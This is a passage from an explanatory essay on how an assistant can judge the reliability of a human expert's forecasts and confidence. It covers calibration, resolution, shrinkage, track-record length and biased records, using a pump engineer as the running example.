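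| | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0.0825 | 0.25 | 0.1675 |
| Ben | 0.0825 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0825 |

Ben's forecasts differ from the outcomes by 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45, so his calibration error is the average of the squares of those numbers. His resolution is as high as it can be, because every group of his days is either all wet or all dry.

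An assistant that knows Ben's record can replace every forecast he gives below 50% with 0% and every one above 50% with 100%, which lowers his Brier score to zero. When he says 55%, for example, rain is certain. Anna's numbers are already correct (it rains 55% of the time when she says 55%), so the assistant can't improve them and her score stays at 0.1675.

Ben's forecasts are better here even without correction. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever Ben's forecast is above 70% gets wet on 200 days and never carries it on a dry day. With Anna's forecasts, the same person gets wet on 245 days and carries it on 45 dry days. Anna's forecasts don't work better at any cut-off.

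But good resolution doesn't always help a person who takes the numbers at face value. A third forecaster might give a 95% chance of rain before every dry day and 5% before every wet one. Her resolution would be as good as Ben's, but her Brier score would be a very poor 0.90. An assistant that can correct her numbers could use them to tell which days will be wet, while anyone who believed them would expect the wrong weather every day. If the assistant has enough of a record to make corrections, it should therefore compare people on resolution and correct their calibration errors.

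Cooke's objection to adding up scores for individual questions is that high resolution can outweigh terrible calibration. He also gives the example of an expert who says that a coin of unknown make-up has a 50% chance of landing heads. After 100 tosses, her total score is the same whether there were 50 heads or 100, although 100 heads would show that her probability was badly wrong. (Murphy's decomposition does reveal the difference. Her Brier score of 0.25 is all base-rate uncertainty after 50 heads, and all calibration error after 100.)

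His objection suits his purpose, because ten or so seed questions are too few to learn how to correct each expert's numbers. The numbers have to be usable as they stand. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes a traveller who lands in a new city, hears the local forecast and has to decide whether to unpack an umbrella. If she knows that the forecast is calibrated, she can apply her usual rule without studying the city's past weather. An assistant that works with the same engineer for years is more like a local, because it can learn from the engineer's record how to correct the stated numbers.

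### Correcting the numbers as they come in

The assistant could see Ben's whole record before correcting it, but in practice it has to correct each forecast before the outcome is known. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) proves that the usual remedy still works under this constraint. Each time the engineer says 90%, the assistant replaces that figure with the share of her 90% claims that have come true so far, then updates the share after the repair.

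In the long run, the replacements' Brier score is lower than hers by at least her calibration error, which is as much as the assistant could have gained by correcting everything in hindsight. The proof holds even if she or the pumps behave inconsistently, or if someone chooses the outcomes to make the method fail.

The method also works if an engineer notices the discount and starts saying 99% when she used to say 90%, because the assistant starts a new tally for 99%. But the new tally starts empty, and a person who keeps changing her numbers can leave the assistant short of data for a long time.

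### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Someone who always states the base rate, like the earlier forecaster who said 30% every morning, is perfectly calibrated but must know the base rate. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that even someone who knows nothing about the weather can be almost sure of good calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts partly at random. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and it appeared seven years after the first version.

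The randomness is essential because, if the forecaster followed a fixed rule, an opponent who controlled the weather could keep the forecasts badly off by making it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but not how today's random choice will turn out.

Foster and Hart's 2021 paper gives the simplest known method. The forecaster uses a fixed set of numbers, such as multiples of 10%, and keeps a tally for each:

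1. For each number, he works out how many rainy days there should have been and how many there were. Suppose he has said 40% on 10 days and 6 were wet, which is 2 too many. He has said 50% on 12 days and 5 were wet, which is 1 too few.
2. If the tally for some number is exactly right, he uses that number today.
3. Otherwise, he finds two neighbouring numbers where the lower one has had too much rain and the higher one too little, such as 40% and 50% here. There is always such a pair, because a 0% forecast can't have had too little rain and a 100% forecast can't have had too much.
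4. He picks one of the two at random, with chances inversely proportional to the sizes of their errors. The errors are 2 and 1, so he says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3.

If it rains, choosing 40% worsens the tally for 40%, while choosing 50% improves the tally for 50%. If it stays dry, the opposite happens. The chances in step 4 make these effects nearly cancel on average, whether or not it rains. The errors in the tallies therefore grow much more slowly than the number of days, and the observed frequencies settle close to the stated numbers. A slight variant reduces the average error to half the spacing between the numbers, or 5 percentage points here.

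Hart's proof is less direct, but it shows why such a method has to exist. If the forecaster knew how the opponent picked the weather, including any randomness, he could state the correct probability each day and would be calibrated. So he has a good reply to every strategy the opponent might use. In a finite game where both sides can randomise, von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees a single strategy that does well against all of them. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected error down to 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an expected error of 10 percentage points.

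The engineer probably doesn't randomize her forecasts. But if several of her 90% claims have failed, she may start saying 70%, which will improve her calibration even though she has learned nothing about pumps. Foster and Hart suggest that balancing past errors like this might help explain why good calibration is so common among election forecasters and superforecasters, though they don't think people do it deliberately. Many of these forecasters also have good Brier scores, which balancing past errors can't guarantee.

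### Would a harder test work?

Checking more patterns can expose a forecaster who passes simpler checks. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) consider weather that repeats two dry days and two wet days forever. Someone who always forecasts a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall, on odd-numbered days and on even-numbered days. But it always rains on the day after two dry days, so checking only those days would catch him. However, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a randomised method can pass every check on any countable list, even a list of every check that a computer program could carry out.

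Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, extended the result to almost any test of a single forecaster. They assume only two things about the test:

- It almost always passes a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever those happen to be.
- It uses only the forecasts made so far and what actually happened.

For any such test, a forecaster who knows how the test works but knows nothing about the subject can randomise their forecasts to pass with almost the same probability as the true expert, however much data is collected.

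One of their examples needs no randomness. Suppose the assistant checks only whether the engineer's average forecast matches the share of claims that came true. She can say 100% whenever her past forecasts have averaged too low, 0% whenever they have averaged too high, and 50% when they are exactly right. Her average will end up close to the share that came true.

The Brier score avoids this problem, because an ignorant forecaster can't guarantee a low one. But it's hard to decide what counts as low. If the assistant accepts only people who score below 0.15, it will reject a perfect expert on faults that really are coin tosses, because nobody can expect to score better than 0.25 on those. Such a test violates the requirement that true experts almost always pass. As Foster and Vohra point out, proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate one forecaster when nobody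 knows how predictable the events are.

The theorem also doesn't cover tests that require a complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every possible sequence of events. Olszewski and Sandroni note that some of these tests catch ignorant forecasters, but no engineer could write down her forecast after every possible history of repairs. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which is thought to be infeasible on ordinary computers. So the theorem implies that passing a test doesn't prove knowledge, but not that a real person could pass every test without it.

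### Checking forecasters against each other

A second forecaster makes the assistant's task much easier. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose a test called cross-calibration, which evaluates each combination of forecasts separately. If one economist keeps putting the chance of rising unemployment at 40% in months when another puts it at 30%, at least one of them must fail the test, because unemployment can't have risen in both 40% and 30% of those months.

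Someone who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others say. If such a person is present, an ignorant forecaster will fail for all but a small set of possible truths, because he can pass only by staying close to the expert's forecasts, and he has no way of knowing what they will be. ("Small" is used here in a technical sense from topology and doesn't mean that those truths are improbable.)

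Cross-calibration is too strict for the pump case because it identifies people who know everything relevant, and the engineer may know only part of it. In the earlier example of 100 claims at 90%, she was right 90 times overall but only 12 times out of 20 when the logs pointed to something else. She would pass an ordinary calibration test but fail cross-calibration against the assistant, even though 12 out of 20 could still reflect real knowledge. The assistant would also fail if it had put the probability of a bearing fault at 20% in all 20 cases.

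The difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the actual outcomes were under one's forecasts than under the other's. If the engineer puts the probability that the bearing is at fault at 90% and the assistant puts it at 20%, a faulty bearing favours the engineer by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 to 1. A sound bearing favours the assistant by 0.8/0.1, or 8 to 1. Multiplying these ratios over many repairs shows whose forecasts fit the facts better.

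*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a test of this general kind can identify which one, to any desired level of certainty, within a fixed amount of time. Foster and Vohra cite a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that forecasters can pass a test designed to pick out the one who knows the truth even if none of them does. Beating a colleague therefore shows only that the engineer forecasts better than the colleague, who may do no better than chance.

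### Does she know when she is right?

The Brier score combines how often the engineer is right with how well her confidence tracks whether she is right, so the assistant may want to look at her confidence separately. Suppose she has diagnosed 100 pumps as having either a bad bearing or a bad seal, and has said each time whether she was sure. She was right 70 times and sure 49 of those times (70%). She was wrong 30 times and sure 12 of those times (40%). "I'm sure" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 70/40, or 1.75, for her being right. Her diagnoses were correct 80% of the time when she was sure and 54% of the time when she wasn't.

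It is hard to compare how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, point out that a shy person may rate every answer as uncertain. A simple correlation between confidence and accuracy would then make her seem unable to tell the difference, when she is only modest. Task difficulty also affects the comparison, because the same person's confidence will appear to separate right from wrong answers better when the task is easier.

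Fleming and Lau recommend a measure called meta-d′, which builds on the d′ used earlier for invented terms. Here, d′ measures how well she tells bad bearings from bad seals. It also limits how informative her confidence can be. If she were guessing, she would be right only by chance and couldn't tell her right answers from her wrong ones. For any d′ above zero, signal detection theory predicts how well her confidence would separate right from wrong answers if she used all her evidence when rating how confident she is. Meta-d′ is the d′ for which this prediction matches how well her confidence actually separates them.

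If the engineer's d′ is 1.5 and her meta-d′ is 1.05, her metacognitive efficiency, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, is 0.7, and about 30% of the evidence behind her diagnoses is missing from her confidence. To decide how much weight a statement deserves, the assistant needs d′ and meta-d′ themselves, not just their ratio. An apprentice whose d′ and meta-d′ are both 0.4 has a perfect ratio, but his confidence is still much less informative than hers. A low ratio suggests that the engineer knows more than her confidence reflects, so it may be worth asking her what she noticed.

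These measures are fairly unreliable for judging one person. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 of them on six large datasets. All 17 fell when Rahnev corrupted some of the confidence ratings, so they do measure what they should. But meta-d′ rose steeply as tasks got easier, and dividing it by d′ slightly overcorrected for this. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, likewise found no existing measure that was independent of how well people did the task. People's ratios also varied a lot from day to day. Even with 400 answers per estimate, reliability across days was only 0.42, where 1 would be perfect.

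An engineer who repairs 30 pumps a year will never give that many answers of similar difficulty. The simple shares above are more practical for her, as long as the assistant doesn't use them to rank her against someone who repairs easier pumps.

### When the questions are mixed

A real record also covers different kinds of question. The engineer may have given probabilities for bearing faults, delivery dates and whether a repair would last until Friday. Scoring these together can make her look knowledgeable when she isn't.

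Suppose she answers 50 questions of the form "Is the seal at fault?", where the answer is yes 10% of the time, and 50 of the form "Will the pump run until Friday?", where it is yes 90% of the time. She knows only these base rates, so she says 10% to every question about seals and 90% to every question about Friday. In the pooled record, the base rate is 50%, her calibration error is zero and her resolution is 0.16, about twice Anna's, even though she can't tell the cases where the seal is at fault from those where it isn't.

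If we reword the Friday question as "Will the pump stop before Friday?", she answers 10% to every question. Her resolution falls from 0.16 to zero, while her Brier score stays at 0.09. Only the wording has changed, so the 0.16 can't have measured any knowledge of individual pumps.

Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, faced this problem with a four-year tournament that had questions about elections, wars, financial markets and epidemics. They calculated the decomposition for many ways of matching up the answers across questions and averaged the results. They also adjusted the weights, because forecasters could update their answers daily, and a question that stayed open for months would otherwise have counted far more than one that closed within a week.

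Their method assumes that everyone forecasts the same questions at the same times. An assistant rarely has such forecasts, because the engineer decides when to speak up and may do so mainly when the fault is obvious. The raw score then reflects the questions more than her knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about individual cases but always says 2% for a fault that occurs 2% of the time scores about 0.02, while Anna, who knows something, scores a worse 0.1675.

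The simplest remedy is to keep separate records for separate kinds of question and to compare each forecast with a reference forecast for the same case. The reference could be the base rate for that kind of fault, or the assistant's own estimate from before it heard the engineer's. In the mixed record above, the engineer would match the base rate on every question and correctly receive no credit.

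Splitting the record also avoids mistaking an easy subject for good judgment. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* notes that differences in task performance can create false correlations between how reliable people's confidence is in one field and in another. If the engineer's confidence looks reliable for both pumps and motors, she may have a general talent for knowing when she is right, or both sets of faults may have been easy.

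### Turning "pretty sure" into a number

Most people don't state probabilities. The engineer is more likely to say that she is "pretty sure" it's the bearing, or that it "could well be" the seal. People mean very different things by such phrases. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

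The assistant could use a fixed dictionary to convert the principal's words into probabilities, with "pretty sure" meaning 80%. If only 65% of her "pretty sure" claims come true, the assistant can't tell whether she is overconfident or meant 65% all along.

Asking her for a number is better when the question matters. If she finds that difficult, the assistant can ask whether she would rather win a prize if the bearing is at fault or if she draws a red ball from a bag of eight red balls and two white ones. If she prefers the bearing, her probability is above 80%, and changing the mixture of balls will narrow it down. This takes time, and few people will put up with it every morning.

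For most of the record, the assistant doesn't need a number from her. Resolution depends only on how she sorts the cases into groups, whatever she calls them. The assistant can treat "pretty sure" as a label and count how often claims with that label come true. If 14 out of 20 did, it can use 70% the next time she says it. This is Foster and Hart's replacement method with a phrase in place of a number. The assistant can use her judgment this way without knowing what she meant by "pretty sure", but it would need to know that to tell whether she is overconfident.

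The method assumes that she uses the phrase consistently. She may say "pretty sure" more readily to a colleague than to the manager who will pay for the repair, or use it for a 30% chance when the fault would be disastrous. People also have many phrases for similar degrees of belief, and each may occur only a few times. Grouping them into three or four levels gives the assistant more cases per level but loses distinctions she may have intended. The assistant can reduce this problem by agreeing with her at the start on a short list of phrases, such as "certain", "pretty sure", "leaning that way" and "no idea".

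## How long a track record must be

After ten repairs, the assistant's list shows that the engineer named the right fault eight times. Luck could explain this, because someone who flips a coin between "bearing" and "seal" has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight of ten right. If 20 technicians at a plant all guess, the chance that at least one does this well is about two in three, and colleagues will recommend that technician.

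Suppose an engineer has been right about eight of ten predictions. Someone who is right 80% of the time has a 30% chance of getting exactly that score, and someone who guesses and is right half the time has a 4.4% chance, so the score is about seven times as likely if she is skilled. The assistant should also consider how common skill is. If half of all engineers are that good and the rest guess, the probability that she is skilled is 87%. If only one in ten is that good, the probability is 43%, and she is more likely to be a lucky guesser.

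### How many cases it takes

Suppose an ordinary engineer is right 60% of the time. The assistant wants a test that mistakes an ordinary engineer for a better one at most 5% of the time, and recognises a better one 80% of the time. The number of cases it needs is roughly

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the ordinary accuracy and p₁ the better one. The constants are the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. The table gives the results, with the smaller numbers raised slightly because the formula is too optimistic for short records.

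| Her true accuracy | Cases needed to tell it from 60% | Time at 30 repairs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14 | 6 months |
| 80% | 35 | 14 months |
| 70% | 140 | almost 5 years |
| 65% | 580 | 19 years |

Halving the difference in accuracy to be detected roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. Comparing two engineers takes more cases than comparing one engineer with a fixed benchmark, because luck affects both records. If one engineer is right 70% of the time and the other 60%, the assistant needs about 280 cases from each to tell them apart.

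Some forecasters will never have a long enough record. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) compares a skilled forecaster of presidential elections with a pundit who flips a coin. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead of the pundit. One who is right 55% of the time needs 559 elections. Telling a forecaster with 89% accuracy from one with 85% takes 2,588 years.

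Rare outcomes cause the same trouble even when there are many cases. England's National Health Service began publishing death rates for individual surgeons in 2013, and Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, calculated how often those figures would identify a dangerous surgeon. The median surgeon had performed 55 colon cancer operations in three years, and about 3% of patients died within 90 days. With 55 operations, a surgeon with triple that death rate had only about a 20% chance of being identified. Raising the chance to 90% would take more than 200 operations. For thyroid surgery, where fewer than one patient in a thousand dies, a whole career would probably be too short to reveal a death rate five times the average. A clean record on rare disasters is therefore weak evidence of skill, and Harrison and colleagues recommend measuring more common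 outcomes. An assistant would likewise learn more from the engineer's everyday diagnoses than from the absence of explosions among her pumps.

Large disagreements can be settled much faster. Suppose that on three pumps she says 90% and the assistant says 20%, and all three turn out to have bad bearings. Each one favours her figure by 4.5 to 1, so together they favour it by 91 to 1. Three cases are enough to show that the assistant's 20% was badly wrong for pumps like these, but not that her 90% was right, because they favour 90% over 60% by only 3.4 to 1.

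### Ten questions and an overconfident expert

A short record can also fail to reveal overconfidence. A severely overconfident person, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, has a 24% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated person on five seed questions. Cooke found that the chance is still 14% with ten questions. The classical model's accuracy test detects such overconfidence 36% of the time with five questions and 54% of the time with ten.

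By Cooke's rule of thumb, it takes about 20 questions to tell a severely overconfident expert from a good one. Even 50 questions aren't enough to tell a perfectly calibrated expert from one whose 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time.

The assistant can do better with ten questions if it only wants to know whether her ranges are too narrow. The standard test checks for any kind of mismatch, so it is less sensitive to this one. If the assistant instead counted the misses and objected to three or more out of ten, it would catch the severely overconfident person 83% of the time and wrongly accuse a calibrated person 7% of the time. Objecting only to four or more would lower those rates to 62% and about 1%.

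Weights based on short records are also unstable. In one study with eight experts and 23 seed questions, a single expert held 77% of the weight. When Cooke recalculated the weights with one question removed at a time, that expert's share ranged from 40% to 100%. Removing one of the questions would have given a colleague more weight than this expert.

### Pulling a short record toward the average

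The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves a person's record toward the average of similar people and moves it further when the record is short:

estimate = (m × group average + number right) / (m + number of cases)

Here m is the number of cases that the group average counts as. If engineers like her are right 60% of the time and m is 20, her estimated accuracy after getting eight out of ten right is (12 + 8) / (20 + 10), or 67%, as if she had already judged 20 other cases and got 12 right. Her true accuracy could still be anywhere from about 50% to just over 80%, but the probability that she is better than average is nearly 80%. If she keeps the same rate for 100 cases, the estimate rises to 77%.

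The right value of m depends on how much engineers' true accuracies vary. If s is the standard deviation of those accuracies and p is the group average, then m = p(1 − p)/s² − 1. An m of 20 corresponds to an s of about 11 percentage points. If s is only 5 points, the group average counts as much as 95 cases and her estimated accuracy is 62%. If s is 20 points, the group average counts as much as 5 cases and her estimated accuracy is 73%.

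The assistant can't read s, the spread in people's true accuracy, directly from their records, because luck spreads those out too. If every engineer had a 60% chance of being right in each case, their records over ten cases would still have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Only the spread beyond that reflects real differences between people.

Shrinkage has a mathematical justification. The statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein proved that, under standard assumptions, when someone estimates three or more averages at once, shrunken estimates have a smaller expected total squared error than the raw figures, as Dharmarathne, Nane and colleagues (2023) explain in *Shrinking the Variance in Experts’ “Classical” Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation*. The guarantee covers only the total, so the estimate for any one person may get worse.

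The practical gains from shrinkage can be modest. Dharmarathne and colleagues applied it to the classical model's weights in two studies with many seed questions. They set the weights with ten questions and tested them on the rest. The panel's accuracy score rose slightly in one study and fell in the other. In 49 further studies, seven questions with shrinkage did about as well as ten without it. The real reduction in questions may be smaller, because the method still used the full set, drawing many samples of seven from it to estimate how unstable the weights were.

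### Choosing the comparison group

An assistant that shrinks toward the wrong average will make a systematic mistake. Hospital league tables show how.

Without shrinkage, the smallest hospitals tend to rank at both the top and the bottom of the table. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007) found this pattern in death rates at 152 English hospital trusts in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* Chance alone produces it when some trusts treat far fewer patients than others.

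Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, dealt with the problem by pulling each hospital's death rate for heart attacks toward the national average. Rates for hospitals with few patients moved furthest and ended up close to that average. In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, George, Ročková and colleagues (2015) argue that this result is mistaken. No single small hospital has enough patients to contradict the prediction that it is roughly average, but small hospitals as a group clearly do worse than average. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) had already shown, using data on more than 200,000 patients, that Medicare's method understated deaths at small hospitals.

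George and colleagues draw a general test from this. Predictions about individuals should add up to the right answer for the group, even though they may be impossible to check one by one. Their own models shrink each hospital's estimate toward those of similar hospitals, taking account of patient numbers, nursing staff and the heart procedures each hospital can perform.

The same error is easy to make with engineers. Suppose veterans, who have opened more than 100 pumps, are right 70% of the time and newcomers 50%. Shrinking everyone's record toward the overall average of 60% would overrate newcomers and underrate veterans. If we instead shrink each record toward the average for that engineer's group, and give that average the weight of 20 cases, a record of eight out of ten gives an estimate of 73% for a veteran and 60% for a newcomer.

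A narrower group resembles the person more closely but contains fewer people, so its average is less certain. The assistant should define the group by a feature that predicts accuracy on this kind of question. Burgman and colleagues' workshops showed that seniority often doesn't, but the number of similar pumps a person has opened and checked plausibly does. The assistant should also choose the group before it looks at her record, or it could pick whichever group supports the answer it already favours.

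### Is it fair to judge her by the group?

The assistant believes the veteran more than the newcomer, even though their records are identical. She would have to be right 80% of the time for 70 cases to reach the 73% that he gets after ten. If she really is good, the assistant trusts her too little because other newcomers have made mistakes.

The case for doing this anyway is that it reduces errors overall and that the assistant has to start somewhere. Ignoring her group would mean comparing her with everyone, which is also a group. Taking eight out of ten at face value would be unfair to people who were unlucky.

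But other things matter besides accuracy. A group's poor average may come from harder pumps or from supervisors who never told its members what the fault was. The assistant's low opinion of newcomers can also perpetuate itself, because if it seldom follows up their claims, nobody finds out which were right, and their records stay short. Some features are unacceptable to use even if they predict accuracy. An employer that trusted engineers less because of their sex or nationality could be breaking the law as well as treating them badly.

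These objections count more against some uses of the estimate than others. If the assistant responds to the newcomer's 60% by asking her what she heard, she loses a minute and gets a chance to show what she knows, but if it ignores her, she has no way to correct the estimate. Features closely tied to the task are also easier to defend, partly because she can change them by opening more pumps.

### When people answer different questions

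Counting a principal's right answers ignores how hard each case was. Getting six out of ten right on faults that baffle everyone else is better evidence of private knowledge than getting eight out of ten right on obvious ones.

Item response theory, which the makers of standardised tests use, deals with this by estimating people's ability and the questions' properties together. In its common two-parameter form,

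probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability. The difficulty b is the ability at which someone has an even chance of being right. The discrimination a measures how sharply the question separates people just above that level from people just below it.

The table compares an average engineer (θ = 0) with a good one (θ = 1) on three kinds of fault. The likelihood ratios show how far one answer should move the assistant toward thinking the engineer is good rather than average.

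| Fault | Average engineer right | Good engineer right | Ratio if she is right | Ratio if she is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (a = 1.5, b = −1) | 82% | 95% | 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Hard (a = 1.5, b = 1) | 18% | 50% | 2.7 | 0.61 |
| Mostly luck (a = 0.3, b = 1) | 43% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.87 |

Solving an easy case is weak evidence of her ability, but failing one is strong evidence against it. For a hard case, success is more informative than failure. When solving a fault depends mostly on luck, neither result reveals much about her ability, so a long record of such faults is weaker evidence than it appears.

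Estimating difficulty and discrimination requires many people to answer the same questions. In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues fitted a related model to 1,194 people's forecasts on 32 questions. They found that the questions' properties were reasonably stable over a month, but for this check they had to assume that all the questions discriminated equally well, because estimating discrimination reliably would have taken more people. A single plant has far too few engineers to fit such a model. The assistant can still roughly gauge difficulty by noting how often other engineers get each kind of fault right, and give her more credit for correctly diagnosing the kinds they often miss.

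### When a record overtakes a test

When a principal has no track record, the assistant might use tests of reasoning instead. In 2018 and 2019, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, organised the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a tournament that allowed researchers to measure when a record becomes a better guide than these tests. SAGE, one of the competing research groups, tested its forecasters before they began.

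In the first season, 326 volunteers spent about 51 minutes on tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge, then forecast some or all of 188 questions about world events. In the second season, 547 paid online workers took a test about a third as long and were then given 398 questions. The researchers calculated each person's skill from the questions that had resolved so far, then checked how well that skill, the test results and background such as education predicted accuracy on later questions. Their version of item response theory also adjusted for timing, because an event is easier to forecast the day before than two months before.

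The tests and background details explained 14% of the differences in people's accuracy in the first season and 11% in the second. Reasoning ability predicted accuracy in both seasons. Education was among the best predictors for the volunteers but useless for the paid workers, few of whom had a degree.

Past performance became the stronger predictor after only 20 questions had resolved. Individuals had often forecast fewer than 20 of these, since the average volunteer forecast just 14 questions all season. But "performance" included how active people were. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made predicted later accuracy better than past accuracy did, perhaps because diligent people kept updating. Among the paid workers, who had to make a minimum number of forecasts each week, past accuracy was the most predictive performance measure from the start.

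After 80 questions in the first season, the full model explained 57% of the differences when it measured skill with item response theory, and 34% when it used simple scores adjusted only for each question's difficulty. A simpler method that adjusted for difficulty and timing explained 41%, but it predicted people's accuracy on later questions held back for testing about as well as item response theory did. For an assistant, this suggests recording how hard each case was and how early the principal made the call, and not worrying much about the statistical model.

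A record's reliability also indicates how far to shrink it toward the group average. In the Good Judgment Project, an earlier tournament, Atanasov and Himmelstein split each active forecaster's questions into random halves of about 21 questions and found that scores on the two halves correlated at 0.74. When two records of n cases correlate at r, the group average is worth n(1 − r)/r cases, so here a forecaster's own record deserved as much weight as the group average after about 7 questions. If m is 20, as in the earlier example, the engineer's record gains weight more slowly, because a count of right and wrong answers discards her probabilities and ignores how hard the cases were.

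### Records that mislead

Everything so far depends on the record being a fair sample of her judgment. Many records aren't, and lengthening a biased record doesn't remove the bias.

People remember their successes better than their mistakes. Suppose an engineer is right 60% of the time but remembers 90% of her correct diagnoses and only half of her mistakes. She will honestly report being right 73% of the time. Vague claims make this worse, since "it could be the bearing" feels like a hit when the bearing is bad and is easy to forget when it isn't. The assistant's own notes can have the same bias if it learns how a repair went only when she chooses to mention it, so it should ask what she found after every repair.

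She may also choose which questions to answer. If she speaks up only when the fault is obvious, she might be right nine times out of ten on the pumps she volunteers an opinion about and no better than guessing on the others. Her 90% then applies only to opinions she volunteers, and would badly mislead an assistant that pressed her for one. The number of questions people choose to answer can also indicate their skill, but not always in the same direction. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, found that good forecasters tended to choose more questions than bad ones, and that accounting for this improved estimates of their ability. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's sample, however, people who answered more questions were somewhat less accurate (the number answered had a correlation of 0.25 with the size of their errors). The assistant shouldn't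 assume either pattern, but asking her about a few pumps chosen at random would show how good she is when she hasn't picked the case.

Related outcomes make a record look longer than it is. A presidential election produces 51 results, counting the District of Columbia, but a forecaster who misjudges the national mood will get many of them wrong together. If the correlation between any two results is ρ, the formula that Grimmer and colleagues give implies that N results are worth only

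N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the 51 results are worth about three. Ten failed bearings from the same bad batch, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth fewer than two, and no number of further bearings from that batch could bring the total above two. If she spotted the bad batch, the assistant should give her credit for one good insight, not ten.

The work may have changed since she built up her record, and past skill carries over to new conditions only in part. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that in Tetlock's study of political experts, calibration inside an expert's specialty correlated at 0.39 with calibration outside it. For the ability to tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't, the correlation was 0.31. Even within one tournament, forecasters' rankings in consecutive seasons correlated at only about 0.4. If the plant has replaced its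 pumps, the assistant can give old cases less weight, but this limits the record's effective length. If each case counts for 90% as much as the one after it, the record can never add up to more than ten cases at full weight.

The assistant never learns some outcomes. An outside workshop may return a pump without a report, or the principal's forecast may concern a date five years away. Sometimes the decision itself hides the outcome, as when nobody opens a pump because the assistant advised against it. If the gaps are unrelated to whether she was right, they only shorten the record. Otherwise they can distort it, and the assistant can calculate the most they could distort it. Suppose she has made 30 claims, and 16 of the 20 with known outcomes were right. Her accuracy on those 20 is 80%, but over all 30 it could be anywhere from 53% to 87%. Following up even three or four of the missing cases,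 chosen at random, may help more than waiting for ten new ones.

### One conversation or many

An assistant that meets the engineer for a single conversation has almost no record of her, so it starts from the average for people like her, and little that happens in an hour will change its estimate much. If she makes three checkable claims, the estimate in the earlier example rises from 60% to 65% when all three prove right and falls to 52% when all three prove wrong. Her account of her past successes adds little unless she can show records made at the time.

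This matters less than it might seem, because the assistant can find out what she knows today without knowing how good she usually is. A single conversation is better suited to checking her claim than to judging her overall. The assistant can ask what she heard and when, and suggest feeling the housing.

With memory across conversations, the assistant can build a real record, though slowly. If she repairs 30 pumps a year and is right 80% of the time, its estimate reaches 72% after one year and 76% after three. Dividing the record by type of fault makes each part short again, but the assistant can use her record on other faults to help estimate her accuracy on one type. Suppose she was right on 9 of 10 bearing faults and 15 of 20 others. Her record on the others, pulled toward the group's 60%, gives 68%. Using that as the starting point for bearings, again worth 20 cases, gives 75%. The more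 alike the faults are, the more weight her record on the others should get.

The assistant needs a record of their disagreements to decide whether to believe her over its own analysis, and this record grows slowest. If they disagree about one pump in five, 30 repairs a year produce six disagreements, so collecting 20 takes more than three years.

If the assistant stores only a note such as "this user is overconfident", the note can remain after the three bad weeks that prompted it, and the assistant can't tell in a later conversation how much evidence supported it. Storing dated claims with their stated probabilities and outcomes allows the assistant to recalculate as cases accumulate, and allows the user to correct wrong entries. The assistant also needs to know that it is still talking to her and not to a colleague using the same account.

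An update to the assistant can make part of the record obsolete. Her past accuracy stays the same, but a better model may agree with her where the old one didn't, so the old list of disagreements no longer shows when she knows something the assistant doesn't. If the assistant has kept the sensor logs, it can make a new list without waiting another three years by running the new model on the old cases, with her claims and the outcomes hidden.

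## Testing whether a person's judgment adds information

Once the assistant has diagnosed the old cases itself, it can check whether it or the engineer was right more often, but this won't show whether she knows anything the assistant doesn't.

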